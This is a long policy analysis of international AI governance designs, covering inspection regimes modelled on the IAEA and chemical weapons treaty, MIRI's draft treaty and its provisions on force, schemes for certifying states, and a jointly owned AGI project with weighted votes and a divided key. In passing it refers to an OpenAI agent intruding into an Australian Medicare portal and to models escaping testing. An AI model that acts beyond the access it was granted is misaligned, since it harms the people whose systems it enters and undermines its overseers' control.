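The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not making them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, these countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare it with the records. Between visits, the agency relies on more than 1,400 cameras and some 23,000 seals. For a long time it looked mainly at what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site its inspectors had been visiting.

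The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that more than 140 states have brought into force. It lets inspectors visit undeclared places and wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site. The state can protect commercial and military secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment, but it must still let the inspectors settle the question that brought them there. The agency makes these visits routinely, and a visit need not imply an accusation.

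A state can also refuse entry. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's 35-member board, where no member has a veto, reported North Korea to the UN Security Council, but the inspectors never got into the sites.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 members and goes further on paper. Any member can demand an inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. This "challenge inspection" works as follows:

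1. The accuser names the site and explains its suspicion to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague.
2. The organisation's 41-member council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. That takes three quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.
3. The accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.
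4. It may dispute the boundary of the site while inspectors monitor the vehicles that leave.
5. It must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival. With the minimum notice, that makes up to five days.
6. Inside, it may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict what the inspectors test for. It must make every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in some other way if it denies full access.

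No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 28 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the United States repeatedly accused Russia and others of violating it. Making a request has risks for the accuser, which might have to reveal how it learned about the site. The accused state has time to clean up, and if inspectors find nothing, it looks innocent. It can then demand an inspection in return, and the convention's executive council can make the accuser pay for an abusive request. States have also had less confrontational options, such as the fact-finding missions that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sent to investigate chemical attacks in Syria.

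American law adds another obstacle. Under section 307 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, the president may refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The convention contains no such exception, and under general treaty law a state cannot use its own statutes to justify a breach. A refusal would therefore breach the convention but be lawful in the United States. Guards at the facility would obey the president, so in practice he decides whether inspectors enter. The United States also reserved a national security exclusion when it accepted the Additional Protocol.

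Congress would probably want a similar clause in any law implementing an AI agreement. The clause would do more damage there, because few American chemical plants matter to national security, whereas a laboratory with a frontier model almost certainly does.

### Looking for a training run

| | Additional Protocol | Chemical weapons challenge | MIRI's challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The IAEA | Any member state | Any party, or the council |
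| Who can stop it | Nobody in advance, though a state may refuse entry | Three quarters of the council, without the accuser or the accused | The United States or China |
| Time to enter | Usually 24 hours | Up to about five days | 24 hours after the council's decision |
| Use so far | Routine | None in 28 years | Not in force |

A serious flaw in the MIRI rules is that a challenge inspection needs the agreement of the whole council. The United States and China, the two states most capable of building superintelligence, could each block an inspection on their own territory. The council also needs consensus to find that a state has broken the agreement, so either could block that finding too. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by requiring a majority vote to stop an inspection and excluding the accused state from the vote. The MIRI agreement could have included both rules.

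The shorter notice is an improvement. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach the cap in about 12 days. Waiting five days would use up much of that time, whereas inspectors who arrived within 24 hours might catch the training run in progress.

What the inspectors could prove is less certain. Uranium leaves particles that a swab can pick up years later, but an operator can delete the records of a training run or send the weights elsewhere over a network. The agreement allows inspectors to search cars leaving the site, but that would not prevent either. The chips would still be there, and an undeclared cluster would violate the agreement whatever it had been used for. At a declared data centre, managed access modelled on chemical weapons inspections would defeat the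 purpose, because the host could log off the computers and leave inspectors to learn almost nothing about training.

The treaty would rely mostly on permanent monitoring at declared sites. Operators would report what their chips had computed, and inspectors could rerun some of the work and compare the results. Inspectors could also measure electricity use or require slow connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one, so slow connections would hinder training but still let finished models run. Sensitive sites could get lighter inspection. Armies may not accept the agreement otherwise, but a government would then know where to hide a forbidden training run.

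Scher and colleagues say the technology for monitoring chips remotely is immature and want human inspectors on site until it improves. In August 2025 they also judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. If that changes, inspectors checking whether anyone is training new models would also have to check what finished models are doing, which may be impossible.

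### Force against states that never agreed

Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" against a state that appears to be building superintelligence, even one that has not joined the agreement. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first. As a last resort, a party could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. It would have to explain itself publicly, limit the harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended, and it could not keep any territory. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

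The threshold for an attack is lower than this suggests, because the agreement presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence. On the assumptions used earlier, a training run at the cap takes about 280,000 H100-hours, which would cost less than $1 million at $3 an hour. A university in a country that never signed could afford that. A strike would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but the attacker judges this first. The council reviews the strike afterwards and decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

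The UN Charter bans the use of force against another state, with two exceptions. The Security Council can authorise it, and Article 51 allows a state to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on the second exception, arguing that superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone so quickly and on such a scale that self-defence may require striking first.

Training a model is not an armed attack, though some governments, including the American one, accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from a dispute over the steamboat *Caroline*, which British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. It requires a need for self-defence that is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no time to deliberate. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a looser test that also considers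 how grave the harm would be and whether the defender will have another chance to prevent it. This test provides the best legal argument for Article XII, since there may be no second chance against a superintelligence. But it still assumes that somebody is planning an attack, while the drafters mainly fear an accident in which a developer loses control of a model it meant to use peacefully.

The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that states carry out such attacks, but don't establish a right to do so. A closer case, which Scher and colleagues do not discuss, is Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981. Israel said it was preventing a future bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation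 of the UN Charter.

Iraq then began a larger and more secret effort to enrich uranium. After the strikes of 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, which could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Force may delay a programme while ending the inspections that would reveal its resumption. The drafters could reply that even a few years' delay is worth having if the alternative is extinction, and given their premises, they would be right.

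Whether Article XII divides sovereignty or overrides it depends on whether the target state has signed the treaty. A state that signs agrees in advance that others may use force on its territory for one purpose, which gives them one of its sovereign rights, though a very dangerous one. In 1960 Cyprus accepted a treaty under which Britain, Greece and Turkey could each take action to restore its constitutional order. Turkey cited that treaty when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the Greek junta, and Turkish troops are still there. Lawyers dispute whether the treaty ever permitted force, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it.

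A state that never signed the treaty has ceded none of its sovereignty. Treaties do not bind outsiders without their consent, so it makes little sense for Article XII to describe a non-party as acting "in violation" of the agreement's limits. The article overrides that state's sovereignty. Henry Maine reasoned in much the same way about Kathiawar when he argued that great powers need not tolerate disorder among small neighbours, whatever rights those neighbours had. The case of a state that has withdrawn is harder, because it accepted when it joined that it would remain exposed to attack. But a promise to let others use force indefinitely, even after the promisor has objected, would be hard to defend in any court.

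A strike authorised by the UN Security Council would have a better claim to the target's consent. Nearly every state has joined the UN and agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, including decisions to use force against threats to peace. The target would therefore have helped to pool the power used against it. A resolution takes nine of the Council's fifteen votes. The United States and China both have permanent seats, so if they agreed on a strike they would need seven more votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Getting that agreement could take too long to stop a training run that lasts days, which is presumably why Article XII makes an appeal to the Council a first step rather than a condition for acting.

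### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither the United States nor China has proposed anything like the MIRI agreement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to take centralised control of AI. China speaks more warmly of international bodies. It proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, and a year later Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But he was calling for open-source models and help for developing countries, neither of which would require China to admit inspectors. In its 2023 governance initiative, China asked states to respect one another's sovereignty over AI.

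On 25 September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions. The American version uses "Super Intelligence", which is Trump's term for AI in general, not for the kind of system MIRI fears. The Chinese version uses "AI". Trump said that weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

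The channel transfers none of the eight rights over training, since each government decides for itself what to report. It may carry few reports at first. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies disclose serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. Still, Scher and colleagues list a hotline between the two governments among the steps that could come before a full agreement.

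The next exchange was due by November. On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations. Xinhua, China's state news agency, said only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

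BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives a broader account, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Bessent's account or Xinhua's. By late November there was no sign of a published text or a separate session of the dialogue. The promise Bessent described concerns the use of AI in war, so it would not limit what either country trains, and it included no way to check compliance. On the day of the meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

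## Certifying states instead of developers

Most governments would rather let outsiders review their laws than inspect their data centres. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a plan that requires only the legal review. An International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify states, and each state would continue to supervise its own developers. Certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified ones. The plan covers only civilian AI, which excludes anything a state builds under its direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. A government could therefore keep its certificate while training a dangerous model in a military laboratory.

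### Standards, audits and import bans

The IAIO would write minimum standards with national regulators and AI companies. Trager and colleagues leave open whether it should be a UN agency, a non-profit or a partnership between governments and companies. They suggest giving the states with the most advanced AI industries more say on its board, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while still representing other states.

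In the version they sketch, a certified state would have to require a licence for three things:

- Models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would have to describe its training method, data and hardware before it started. MIRI's agreement would ban new models above the same figure.
- Companies that train models above a certain size. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have obeyed earlier rules.
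- Data centres with more than, say, 1,000 advanced chips. They would have to account for the chips they buy and turn away unlicensed customers.

Auditors would check whether the state had put the standards into law and whether its officials could enforce them. The second test comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, which judges states on 11 practical outcomes as well as their laws. A state without the necessary experts could ask the IAIO to monitor its developers, but would still impose any penalties itself.

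The import bans would be national laws that allow the sale of relevant AI products only if every state in the supply chain has a certificate. Members could also stop exporting chips and models to states without one. In a stronger version, a state would have to enact these bans to keep its own certificate. Punishing another state usually takes political effort, so many governments leave it to others. Under this scheme, the penalties would already be law, so governments would have to make an effort to avoid imposing them. Trager and colleagues admit that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

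### Ardenia fails its audit

Suppose that Ardenia, an invented country, has one large developer, Solane, which sells a model abroad.

1. Ardenia has passed the licensing laws, and the IAIO's auditors approve them. But the regulator has six staff, has never refused a licence, and cannot check whether a training run took place on the chips that Solane declared.
2. The IAIO lists these faults and offers to monitor Solane itself until the regulator can. Ardenia's parliament declines the offer and votes no more money. A year later the IAIO withdraws the certificate.
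3. Solane can no longer sell its model in Germany. The ban is German law, and German officials enforce it.
4. A Brazilian carmaker has used Solane's model to design its brakes. Brazil has a certificate, but the car's supply chain now includes uncertified AI, so the carmaker has to drop Solane or lose its German customers.
5. Countries that make advanced chips stop sending them to Ardenia.
6. Solane threatens to move abroad. Parliament finds the money, and the IAIO agrees to a new audit.

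The fourth step would be the hardest to enforce, because a customs officer inspecting a brake cannot tell which AI model helped design it. Trager and colleagues mention forestry, where certifiers follow timber from the forest to the shop, and techniques for marking digital files, but they concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. Published model weights are even harder to control, since anyone can download them without going through customs. The ban would work best against models that companies sell under their own names.

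Ardenia has kept most of its rights over training. It still licenses, inspects, halts and punishes, and no foreign official has entered a data centre there or given Solane an order. Trager and colleagues say that letting governments choose how to meet the standards would "preserve national sovereignty". It would also protect trade secrets, because the IAIO's staff would deal with Ardenia's regulator and would not need to inspect Solane. In this report's terms, Ardenia has transferred nothing, since its parliament can repeal the licensing laws at any time. But repeal would be expensive, and the IAIO would make the final decision on one question, whether Ardenia's oversight is good enough.

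### Planes, ships and banks

Trager and colleagues borrow from three bodies that already assess states. One of them, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits how governments oversee aviation but leaves any penalty to national regulators. One such regulator, the US Federal Aviation Administration, downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021, which stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. Mexico regained its rating in September 2023, after changing its aviation law.

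The International Maritime Organization also audits states, and ports may detain ships from countries that fall short. But shipowners can choose where to register their ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40 per cent of the world's tonnage, though few of the owners live there. Developers could likewise choose a lenient state. Models would also be harder to inspect than ships in port, because a country that buys access to a model over the internet sees only the model's answers.

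The clearest case of a listing that changed a state's law comes from money laundering. In June 2000 the FATF put the Philippines on a list of uncooperative countries. The Philippines had strict bank secrecy and no law against money laundering. A year later the FATF threatened to impose countermeasures from 30 September 2001, which could have slowed the billions of dollars that Filipinos abroad sent home each year. President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo signed the country's first Anti-Money Laundering Act on 29 September.

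The FATF thought the act too weak, partly because banks had to report only transactions above 4 million pesos. It set another deadline of 15 March 2003. Eight days before that deadline, Arroyo signed an amendment that lowered the threshold to 500,000 pesos, and the FATF removed the country from the list in 2005. The Philippine Congress passed both laws, so it formally kept its full right to make rules. But a body that the Philippines had not joined had largely decided what the laws should contain and when Congress should pass them.

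The threat was less successful in changing officials' behaviour. The FATF listed the Philippines again from 2021 to 2025, this time mainly because of weak enforcement. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but add that nobody can easily measure whether money laundering has fallen. They also credit the aviation system with a drop in accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite a huge rise in passengers. Better engines, radar and navigation must account for much of the drop.

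### Consent under threat of exclusion

A government that passes a law to escape a trade ban has a choice, though a constrained one. As the dispute between the basket and chunk views of sovereignty showed, duress can explain how a state lost a right without settling what sovereignty is. But duress still matters to whether the state is obliged to comply with what it signed.

International law places few limits on economic pressure between states. Some governments wanted the rule against treaties obtained by force in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to cover economic pressure too, but the conference that adopted the convention in 1969 only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to treat an American trade embargo on Nicaragua as unlawful intervention.

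Trade law is more relevant, because most states have already promised not to exclude one another's goods arbitrarily. Trager and colleagues think the import bans would probably survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO), since they would protect life and follow agreed international standards. An earlier dispute partly supports them. The United States had banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets, and India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a state may sometimes make access to its market depend on another state's policies. But it ruled against the United States for requiring other countries to adopt essentially the same rules as its own, and for negotiating seriously with only some of the countries affected. It upheld a more flexible version of the ban in 2001. An import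 ban that accepted different AI laws with comparable results would have a fair chance of surviving a challenge, although the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019.

Legality does not settle whether the consent is genuine. The American philosopher Robert Nozick suggested in 1969 that a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than in the normal course of events, and an offer if it would leave them better off. Under that test, closing a market where Solane already sells its model is a threat, while opening a closed one is an offer. A threat can still be justified when the other party is endangering people, as Ardenia may be, and more easily if Ardenia had a vote on the standards and has a way to regain its certificate.

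Treating states unequally would weaken the case for certifying them. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for how well officials could find out who owned American companies, but it never put the country on its grey list or blacklist. The IAIO's members would find it just as hard to give up American AI. Under the licensing rules sketched in 2023, they might have to, because in autumn 2026 the United States had no federal law requiring a licence for a frontier training run. The European Union had no such law either.

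### Chips as the inducement

An import ban would have little effect on a state that trains models only for its own use, but that state still needs chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, therefore makes access to chips the main incentive to comply. An International AI Agency would set safeguards and check that states and companies followed them. Under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly restricts exports of nuclear material.

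Belfield argues that because there are few suppliers, the agreement would need the active support of only a few places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling chips would not help a state for long, because newer ones would soon outperform them. The restrictions would cover less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, so ordinary computing would continue.

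His agency would also intrude further than the IAIO. It would monitor particular companies and computing clusters, at first remotely and perhaps later with visits to data centres. For one of the later phases, he considers chips that stop working properly without regular electronic permission. Whoever gave that permission could halt a training run by withholding it, regardless of the host state's law.

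Belfield thinks the agency would probably start without China. He expects importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates to resent the restrictions, and critics to call the agreement as unfair as the nuclear one. He replies that American export controls already deny chips to many states, and that under his agreement they would at least know how to get access. That would be true only if exporters based their decisions on the agency's findings and not on their own foreign policy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that governments restricting frontier AI publish their criteria and process, which would be a sensible minimum here too.

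### Three layers

Daniel Stauffacher's ICT4Peace Foundation, in Geneva, starts from what states should be free to decide for themselves. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, divides AI governance into three layers:

1. A binding core would cover two dangers: that people lose control of the most capable models, and that somebody uses such models for biological, cyber or military attacks. It would apply only to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also showed abilities well beyond earlier ones.
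2. States would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods, documentation and formats for reporting incidents.
3. Everything else, including content rules, data policy and industrial strategy, would remain national.

Stauffacher argues that no country gives up much by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country. But countries that agree to avoid a disaster would still have to agree on who decides whether a particular training run might cause one. He would have a UN scientific panel review the threshold, but names nobody to inspect a model, halt a run or act against a state that breaks the rules.

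He prefers bank regulation to aviation as a model. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left the rest of banking to national rules. This is a good precedent for choosing a narrow target. It is a poor one for a binding core, because the Basel Committee, which wrote many of the standards, cannot make law, and each country had to enact them itself.

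Stauffacher also wants richer states to share computing power and open models, so that the core doesn't look like an attempt to keep others from catching up. He warns that many people in poorer countries think the nuclear powers didn't share as much peaceful technology as they had promised in return for restraint.

| Right | Trager and colleagues | Belfield | Stauffacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set rules | IAIO sets minimum standards, states legislate | Agency sets safeguards, states legislate | Binding treaty for extreme risks, states for the rest |
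| License | States | States | Left open |
| Inspect | States inspect developers, IAIO audits states | States, with the agency monitoring and perhaps visiting | Left open |
| Halt | States | States, unless chips need outside permission | Left open |
| Punish | States | States | Left open |
| Hold chips or weights | Developers | Developers, if exporters supply the chips | Developers |
| Act against a defaulting state | Members, through trade | Chip exporters | Left open |
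| Have the last word | IAIO, on certificates only | Agency, on compliance | Left open |

Stauffacher's scheme makes reporting formats voluntary, so it would not have required anyone to tell Australia about the Medicare intrusion sooner unless the treaty counted the intrusion as a loss of control. Under the other two schemes, Australia could have asked whether American oversight met the standard. If it did not, American exports or chip supplies would have been at risk.

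### Private bodies first

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, thinks governments should start with domestic AI governance. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that each country has a broad right to choose how it uses AI, which only catastrophic harms should limit. He doubts that anyone could enforce such limits without monitoring AI use worldwide. He also sees no political path to a global regime while the United States and China are rivals. A country with a working system could export it later, and private organisations operate across borders more easily than governments do.

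In his proposal, a government commission would license several competing private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm their customers caused by misusing a model. A private body that ignored breaches could lose its licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose that protection.

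American states have begun to legislate along these lines. Connecticut's governor signed a pilot scheme for independent verifiers into law in June 2026, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026). In September, California created a class of auditors with state credentials. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that developers do not need an audit to do business there, though an audit can reduce their liability.

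Ball's private bodies would still need a state. He calls the government commission the "source of all authority" that they hold. Developers that join would gain immunity in court, which only a state can grant and which applies only within its borders. An American certificate would not protect a developer from a lawsuit in France unless French law recognised it. The immunity covers misuse by customers, so it would not have applied to OpenAI's own agent in the Medicare portal. Ball accepts that a developer should probably be liable if a model escapes from testing and harms people. Australians would still have had to find out about the intrusion before they could sue.

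Ball is right that domestic regulation should come before international regulation, and Trager and colleagues partly agree, since they assume that the leading states will already have regulators when the IAIO starts work. But domestic rules don't protect a country from a developer in a state that has none, and an import ban is one of the few peaceful ways to pressure that state.

### Do any AI laws already work this way?

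No major AI law of 2025 or 2026 appears to make market access depend on how another state supervises its developers. The EU's AI Act places its duties on the developer, wherever it is based. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative but does not assess their home governments. Unpublished rules or agreements, such as a chip deal, could still contain such a condition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out defence and national security rules because governments often do not publish them.

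The nearest attempt at certifying states was a rule on chip exports that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and exempted 18 allies and partners. The administration sorted countries mainly by their relations with the United States and the risk that chips would reach its rivals, with little regard for how well they oversaw AI training. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

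European data-protection law comes much closer to the IAIO's method. The European Commission assesses other countries' laws, and personal data can flow freely only to countries whose protection it finds adequate. This has even led the United States to change its surveillance rules. In July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's approval of the United States because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data and Europeans had too little redress. In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limited such surveillance and created a new body to review complaints, and the Commission renewed its approval the following July. Companies kept transferring data in the meantime under special contracts, so the United States never faced complete exclusion. A later president can also revoke the order without the EU's consent.

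## A jointly owned project to build advanced AI

Under certification, private companies build the models. Several plans would instead have states build the most advanced AI themselves in a jointly owned project. One example is the international monopoly that Emery-Xu and colleagues derived from the plans of 1946.

William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher, sets out one such plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than humans can. He calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that ran the first global network of communications satellites. He expects many of the details to be wrong but includes them so that people can criticise them. Because the plan gives percentages, a government can also work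 out how much its vote would count.

### How Intelsat shared its votes

The United States could have built the satellite network alone. COMSAT, a private company Congress had created for the purpose, ordered the first satellite before any treaty existed. But the US government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union in developing countries, and it needed other states to build ground stations or let Americans build them. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the interim agreements took only two years to negotiate. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed them in August 1964.

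Members put in capital and paid for the service, and in return they got a share of the profits and free access to the technical information. Each member's votes were based on its expected use of the service, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long American domestic calls, such as those to Hawaii, and the United States started with just over 60 per cent of the votes. Members that joined later could together hold no more than 17 per cent, which kept the American share above half.

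The United States needed 12.5 points beyond its own for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. The Europeans could therefore delay a launch but could not stop it if Canada, Japan and Australia sided with the United States. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

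The allies accepted these terms because the United States promised to renegotiate them. The permanent agreements, in force from February 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent regardless of how much the country used the system, and required COMSAT to hand over management by 1979. American officials had expected to lose influence, but had wanted control over the early choices, above all the choice of satellites that stay over one point on the equator and work with simple ground stations. By 1969 these satellites reached every inhabited continent. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

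MacAskill copies the promise to renegotiate. His interim treaty would last until five years after the project develops AGI or until 2045, whichever comes first. I think this is the weakest part of the analogy. The Europeans could expect a better deal later because they were catching up in satellites and the network still needed their ground stations. Five years after AGI, the state with most control over it may need very little from its partners. Forethought concedes that the United States might be less willing to give up influence later if its lead were growing.

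### Members, money and the training ban

The plan has nine founding members. Five already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany join them because they are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would not be a founder because MacAskill hopes that China will join too, but it could join later.

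| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders, together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10%, half of it split equally and half by population |
| Later investors, including companies | 23%, sold in stages |

Founders invest and take profits in proportion to their shares. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the countries in good standing pay nothing for their 10 per cent, the other shareholders have to raise the whole trillion. The United States would then pay about $578 billion, and the other eight founders about $21 billion each on average. With some 190 countries in good standing, Brazil would receive roughly 0.16 per cent of the project, and Nauru about 0.03 per cent.

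Members would give up most of their right to train frontier models outside the project. Any outside training run of more than 10²⁷ FLOP would need the project's approval, along with checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. This limit is a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a thousand times the cap in MIRI's draft treaty, so ordinary AI companies could keep operating below it. A non-member country would remain in good standing if it respected the limit and did not attack members. It could buy access to the project's models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. A non-member that broke either condition would lose all trade in AI.

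### Counting the votes

Most decisions need a simple majority. The United States has 52 per cent of the votes, so it wins every such vote even if all the others, with 48 per cent between them, vote against it. The others therefore have no voting power on these decisions.

Major decisions need two thirds of the vote, so the United States needs another 14.7 points, or about 31 per cent of the votes it does not hold. Intelsat's rule for important decisions required almost exactly the same proportion of the other members' votes. The United States can block a proposal alone, while the other members can block one only if they withhold more than 33.3 of their 48 points.

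The draft treaty attached to the plan lists the major decisions:

- which company builds the AI
- limits on the goals that developers give it, for example that it must not be loyal to one country
- when to deploy a model or publish its weights
- whether to pass the intellectual property to private companies
- whom to refuse as a member, and which outsiders are in good standing
- how to enforce the agreements, and any amendment to the treaty.

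A safety policy for development would also need a two-thirds vote. The decisions that require one do not include approving a member's own large training run or changing the 10²⁷ limit, which the draft leaves to the organisation. Read literally, the draft would let the United States license a private run in Texas and refuse one in Seoul without anyone else's vote. The Koreans could argue that lowering the limit amends the treaty, but it would be harder to argue that a decision on a single licence does.

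The main text of Forethought's proposal also requires two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty leaves this requirement out. The requirement would shift power a great deal, as measured by the Banzhaf index, which counts how often each voter is decisive, meaning that a winning coalition would lose without it. Suppose that every share carries a vote and that each of the four groups in the table above votes together, much as the Europeans negotiated together over Intelsat.

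Under the two-thirds rule alone, every winning coalition needs the United States plus either the other founders (52 + 15 = 67) or the later investors (52 + 23 = 75). The United States is decisive in all six such coalitions, while the other founders and the later investors are each decisive in two. Countries in good standing are never decisive, because their 10 points bring the United States only to 62, and it doesn't need them once either of the other groups joins. If six founders must also agree, no coalition can win without the other founders, and they and the United States can pass anything by themselves.

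| Rule | United States | Other founders | Later investors | Countries in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two thirds of votes | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Two thirds of votes and six founders | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The second requirement therefore protects the eight smaller founders very well. But it leaves the later investors with no power when the founders agree, even though they would put up more money than those eight. China is welcome to invest, but even if it bought all 23 per cent, it could not stop a major decision that the nine founders supported.

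Companies may also buy shares, but without votes, which creates a further problem. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and the count ignored their shares, only 77 percentage points would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those, or 67.5 per cent, giving it a two-thirds majority on its own. It would also have this majority on the first day, before the project had sold any of those shares. Under the draft treaty, the other members would then have no power over anything. Measuring the two-thirds threshold against all shares, sold or unsold, would prevent this, as would restoring the requirement for six founders.

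### Switches and a divided key

Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding state would have access to "kill switches" in the data centres, in case the United States tried to take the centres over. The plan does not specify whether one state could use the switches alone. If one state could, New Zealand, with perhaps 2 per cent of the votes, could stop a run that all the other founders wanted. If New Zealand needed other states to agree, its protection would depend on how many had to.

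MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept such switches. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a milder version, suggested by the researcher Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would limit what a small state could do to the others, and the United States would keep all of its own chips even if the others destroyed theirs.

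The project would encrypt the model weights so that unlocking them would require at least six of the nine founders. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing. The project would hide the key in a curve described by a polynomial of degree five and give each founder one point on it. It takes six points to determine such a curve, just as it takes two to determine a straight line. Any six founders could therefore reconstruct the key together, but any five would learn nothing about it.

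Dividing the key protects the model's weights in storage, but chips normally have to decrypt them to train or run the model. The divided key is therefore good protection against a thief but much weaker protection against the host, because in an American data centre, American officials could reach the machines while the weights are decrypted. To prevent this, the founders would have to keep the decrypted weights inside hardware that the host could not open, and trust whoever made that hardware.

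### Three rival designs

The Multinational AGI Consortium goes further than Intelsat for AGI. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed it in 2023 as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban all other advanced AI development, jointly support the Consortium and share the benefits fairly. They did not work out the rules for enforcing the ban or argue that states would accept it. A state could not judge from the proposal whether it would be pooling its right to train advanced AI or handing that right to whoever came to dominate the Consortium.

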